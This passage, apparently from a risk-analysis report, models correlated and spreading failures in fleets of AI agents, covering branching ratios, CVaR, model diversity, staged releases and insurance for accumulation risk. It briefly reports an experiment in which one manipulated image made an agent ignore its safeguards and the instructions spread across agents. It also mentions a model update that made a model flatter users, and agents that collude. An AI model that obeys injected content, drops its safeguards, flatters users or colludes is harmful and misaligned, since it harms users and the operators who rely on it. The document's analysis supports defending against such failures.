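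Both results also assume that copying adds peers' harm to an agent's own, as when one trader's sales provoke others to sell. If each agent instead replaces part of its own answer with its peers' answers, giving weight $\lambda$ to them and $1-\lambda$ to itself, the fleet's average goes back to $MB + \bar\xi$, and both the multiplier and the tail from copying under stress disappear. This assumes that agents copy all their peers equally. If they all copy the same agent, that agent's errors don't average out.

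Nagaraj and Lee describe an experiment on how much AI agents copy, in which Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a trading task previously given to finance professionals. The models followed their own private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. When told to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd in some of the cases where doing so was profitable. So how much they copy depends partly on the operator's instructions. No experiment has tested whether copying increases under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call that assumption a conjecture.

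### When one failure spreads

A failure can also start in one agent and spread to others, for example through shared passwords or a malicious message. The most important quantity is then the branching ratio $\beta$, the average number of agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, $\beta$ is the average number of connections per agent times the chance that a failure passes along a connection.

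If $\beta$ is below 1, outbreaks die out. If it is above 1, an outbreak can reach a share $S$ of the fleet, where

$$S = 1 - e^{-\beta S}.$$

This share is 31% for a ratio of 1.2 and 80% for a ratio of 2.

Below the threshold, a larger fleet dilutes the failure. With a ratio of 0.8, an outbreak reaches about five agents on average, which is 0.5% of a fleet of 1,000 and 0.005% of a fleet of 100,000. Above the threshold, an outbreak reaches the same share of the fleet however large the fleet is.

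This comparison holds only if each agent keeps the same number of connections. Suppose instead that any agent can message any other, and a compromised agent has a 1% chance of compromising each of the others. With 50 agents the ratio is about 0.5, but with 200 it is about 2, and one failure can compromise 80% of the fleet, a risk the smaller fleet didn't have.

An operator who checks only the technical connections may underestimate the ratio, because agents can also persuade each other to do harmful things. If technical flaws contribute 0.8 and persuasion 0.4, the total is 1.2. These contributions can be added only if a persuaded agent can also pass on the technical flaw. If it can pass on only the message, one of the two has to exceed 1 by itself for the failure to keep spreading.

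This kind of spread is possible with current technology. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Gu and colleagues on networks of up to a million agents. A single manipulated image made one agent ignore its safeguards, and the instructions then spread through routine exchanges between agents.

### How large is the shock?

The limit of 21 follows from the assumption that a shock of fixed size hits every agent. Nagaraj and Lee's simulations match their formula to within about 1%, which confirms the algebra but doesn't test the assumption. If the shock hit only a tenth of the agents, the limit would be 3. Whether adding agents dilutes a shared failure therefore depends on how often such shocks occur, how many agents they hit and how much harm they do.

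One fault can affect many agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, gives several examples. In 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, and withdrew the update about a week later. Researchers also found a flaw that could leak customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce product. But security researchers found most of the known vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them at scale. These examples provide little evidence about the size of the worst losses.

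As with bank defaults, an operator's records may be too short to show how often such shocks occur. Even 1,000 days without one can't rule out a daily probability of 0.3%. At that probability, a shock of size 100 would add 6 to the CVaR at 5%. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that a fleet's entire history may contain one such event or none, and recommend testing a range of assumed values.

The probability of a shared failure may also rise with fleet size. An attack on a widely used model can take the same effort to develop whether it works on ten agents or ten thousand, so a larger fleet is a more attractive target.

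Even when agents fail together, an operator can't tell why from the fleet's average harm, because a shared flaw, a spreading failure and mutual copying can all produce the same pattern. To find the cause, the operator would have to deliberately change something, such as which agents can message each other.

### What reduces the shared risk?

Using several models splits one large shock into smaller ones. Suppose a very large fleet is split equally among several models. Each model has an independent shock with the same 1% probability and the same harm of 100 per affected agent.

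| Models | Chance that at least one fails | CVaR at 5% | CVaR at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 21 | 101 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 21 | 23 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 11.9 | 15.4 |

Going from one model to five doesn't change the CVaR at 5%. Each shock does a fifth of the damage, but shocks are about five times as common, and all of them still fall within the worst 5% of runs. The CVaR at 1% does improve, falling from 101 to 23.

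Busse and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced one crisis per policy period with six smaller, independent ones. The CVaR-based cost of capital barely fell, from 0.323 to 0.313, when the crisis probability was 0.1%, but it fell from 2.97 to 0.56 when the probability was 1%.

Diversity therefore helps most when large joint failures are disproportionately harmful, as they were for the insurers that shared a risk model. If a hospital suffers harm only when more than half of its robots fail at once, a fleet that shares one model causes harm on 1% of runs. With five independent models, at least three must fail together, which happens on about one run in 100,000.

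Real models do not fail independently, so the table is a best case. If half of each model's 1% chance of failure came from a cause common to all five, the CVaR at 1% would be more than 60 instead of 23.

Separation limits how many agents one event can reach. A developer can release an update to a tenth of the fleet first, and stop if those agents misbehave. If the fault always shows up in time, this staged release lowers the limit from 21 to 3, even though every agent runs on the same model. Separation can also contain failures that spread between agents. Dividing a fleet into four isolated groups cuts the largest outbreak from a single starting point to a quarter of its former size. An attacker could still start an outbreak in each group, and the groups aren't isolated if their agents can message each other.

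Removing one shared dependency eliminates only one cause of joint failure. Agents built on five different models can still fail together if they all rely on the same faulty tool or cloud service. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies provide the models for more than 80% of deployments, and three provide about 60% of the cloud services that agents run on. They note that most application developers keep a backup model from another provider. A backup helps if the main model goes offline, but not if the main model keeps running and gives bad answers that nobody notices.

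Nagaraj and Lee prove that when no one can undo the harm, only preventing the action or exposing fewer agents to the shock lowers the limit. Detection doesn't lower it, because they assume detection comes after the action. Requiring a person to approve each payment before it goes out counts as prevention in their scheme, so the result is not an argument against human review in general.

### How insurers handle it

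Insurers call this problem accumulation risk, meaning that one event can cause claims on many policies at once. Trout and colleagues distinguish three sources:

- single points of failure, such as a model provider
- outside events that affect many customers, such as a court ruling that expands liability
- interactions among agents, such as feedback loops between trading programs

For now, insurers mostly exclude such losses or limit cover to tens of millions of dollars. An exclusion protects the insurer but leaves the shock with the customers. In the example with one model, an insurer that excluded the shock would expect to pay 1 per agent. If it covered the shock, its expected payment would be 2. It would also need capital for bad years. Under Busse and colleagues' pricing rule, which charges 15% a year on the gap between CVaR and mean, the premium before expenses would be

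$$2 + 0.15 \times (21 - 2) = 4.85.$$

Trout and colleagues propose a premium formula that multiplies the expected loss by a factor for accumulation risk. The right factor depends on the insurer's other customers, just as a robot's share of the team's CVaR depends on the other robots. A company whose agents run on one provider's model adds little to this risk if the insurer's other customers use different providers, but much more if they all use that provider too.

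The report doesn't estimate the factor. It judges accumulation risk to be low or manageable for now, but expects this to change quickly as companies come to depend on a few providers. It calls for scenarios that estimate the losses expected once in 100 or 250 years, and for data on how many agents rely on the same models and tools, which it says nobody tracks systematically. The lead author works for a company that insures AI agents and so has a commercial interest in the subject, although the other authors come from many organisations.

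Hammond and colleagues approach the problem from AI safety. They classify failures by the agents' goals: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. They discuss correlated failure under network effects, one of seven factors that make such failures more likely, because many agents may depend on a few similar models, whose training data also overlap. They recommend using a variety of models, monitoring agents for correlated behaviour and introducing updates gradually.

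Their framework covers causes that the common-shock model leaves out, including conflict and collusion. But it is qualitative and has no measure of loss, so we can't use it to tell whether five models are enough or whether a staged release would achieve more. Trout and colleagues use its categories for the risks from interacting agents, and also ask who pays. Neither work gives the probability and size of shock that Nagaraj and Lee's formula requires.

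The frameworks also differ on who could reduce the risk. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents of several organisations with agreed rules, and agents on the open internet. An organisation has less control in each successive setting. A hospital can choose different models for its own robots, but it may not know which models its suppliers use, though an insurer that covers the hospital and its suppliers could ask.
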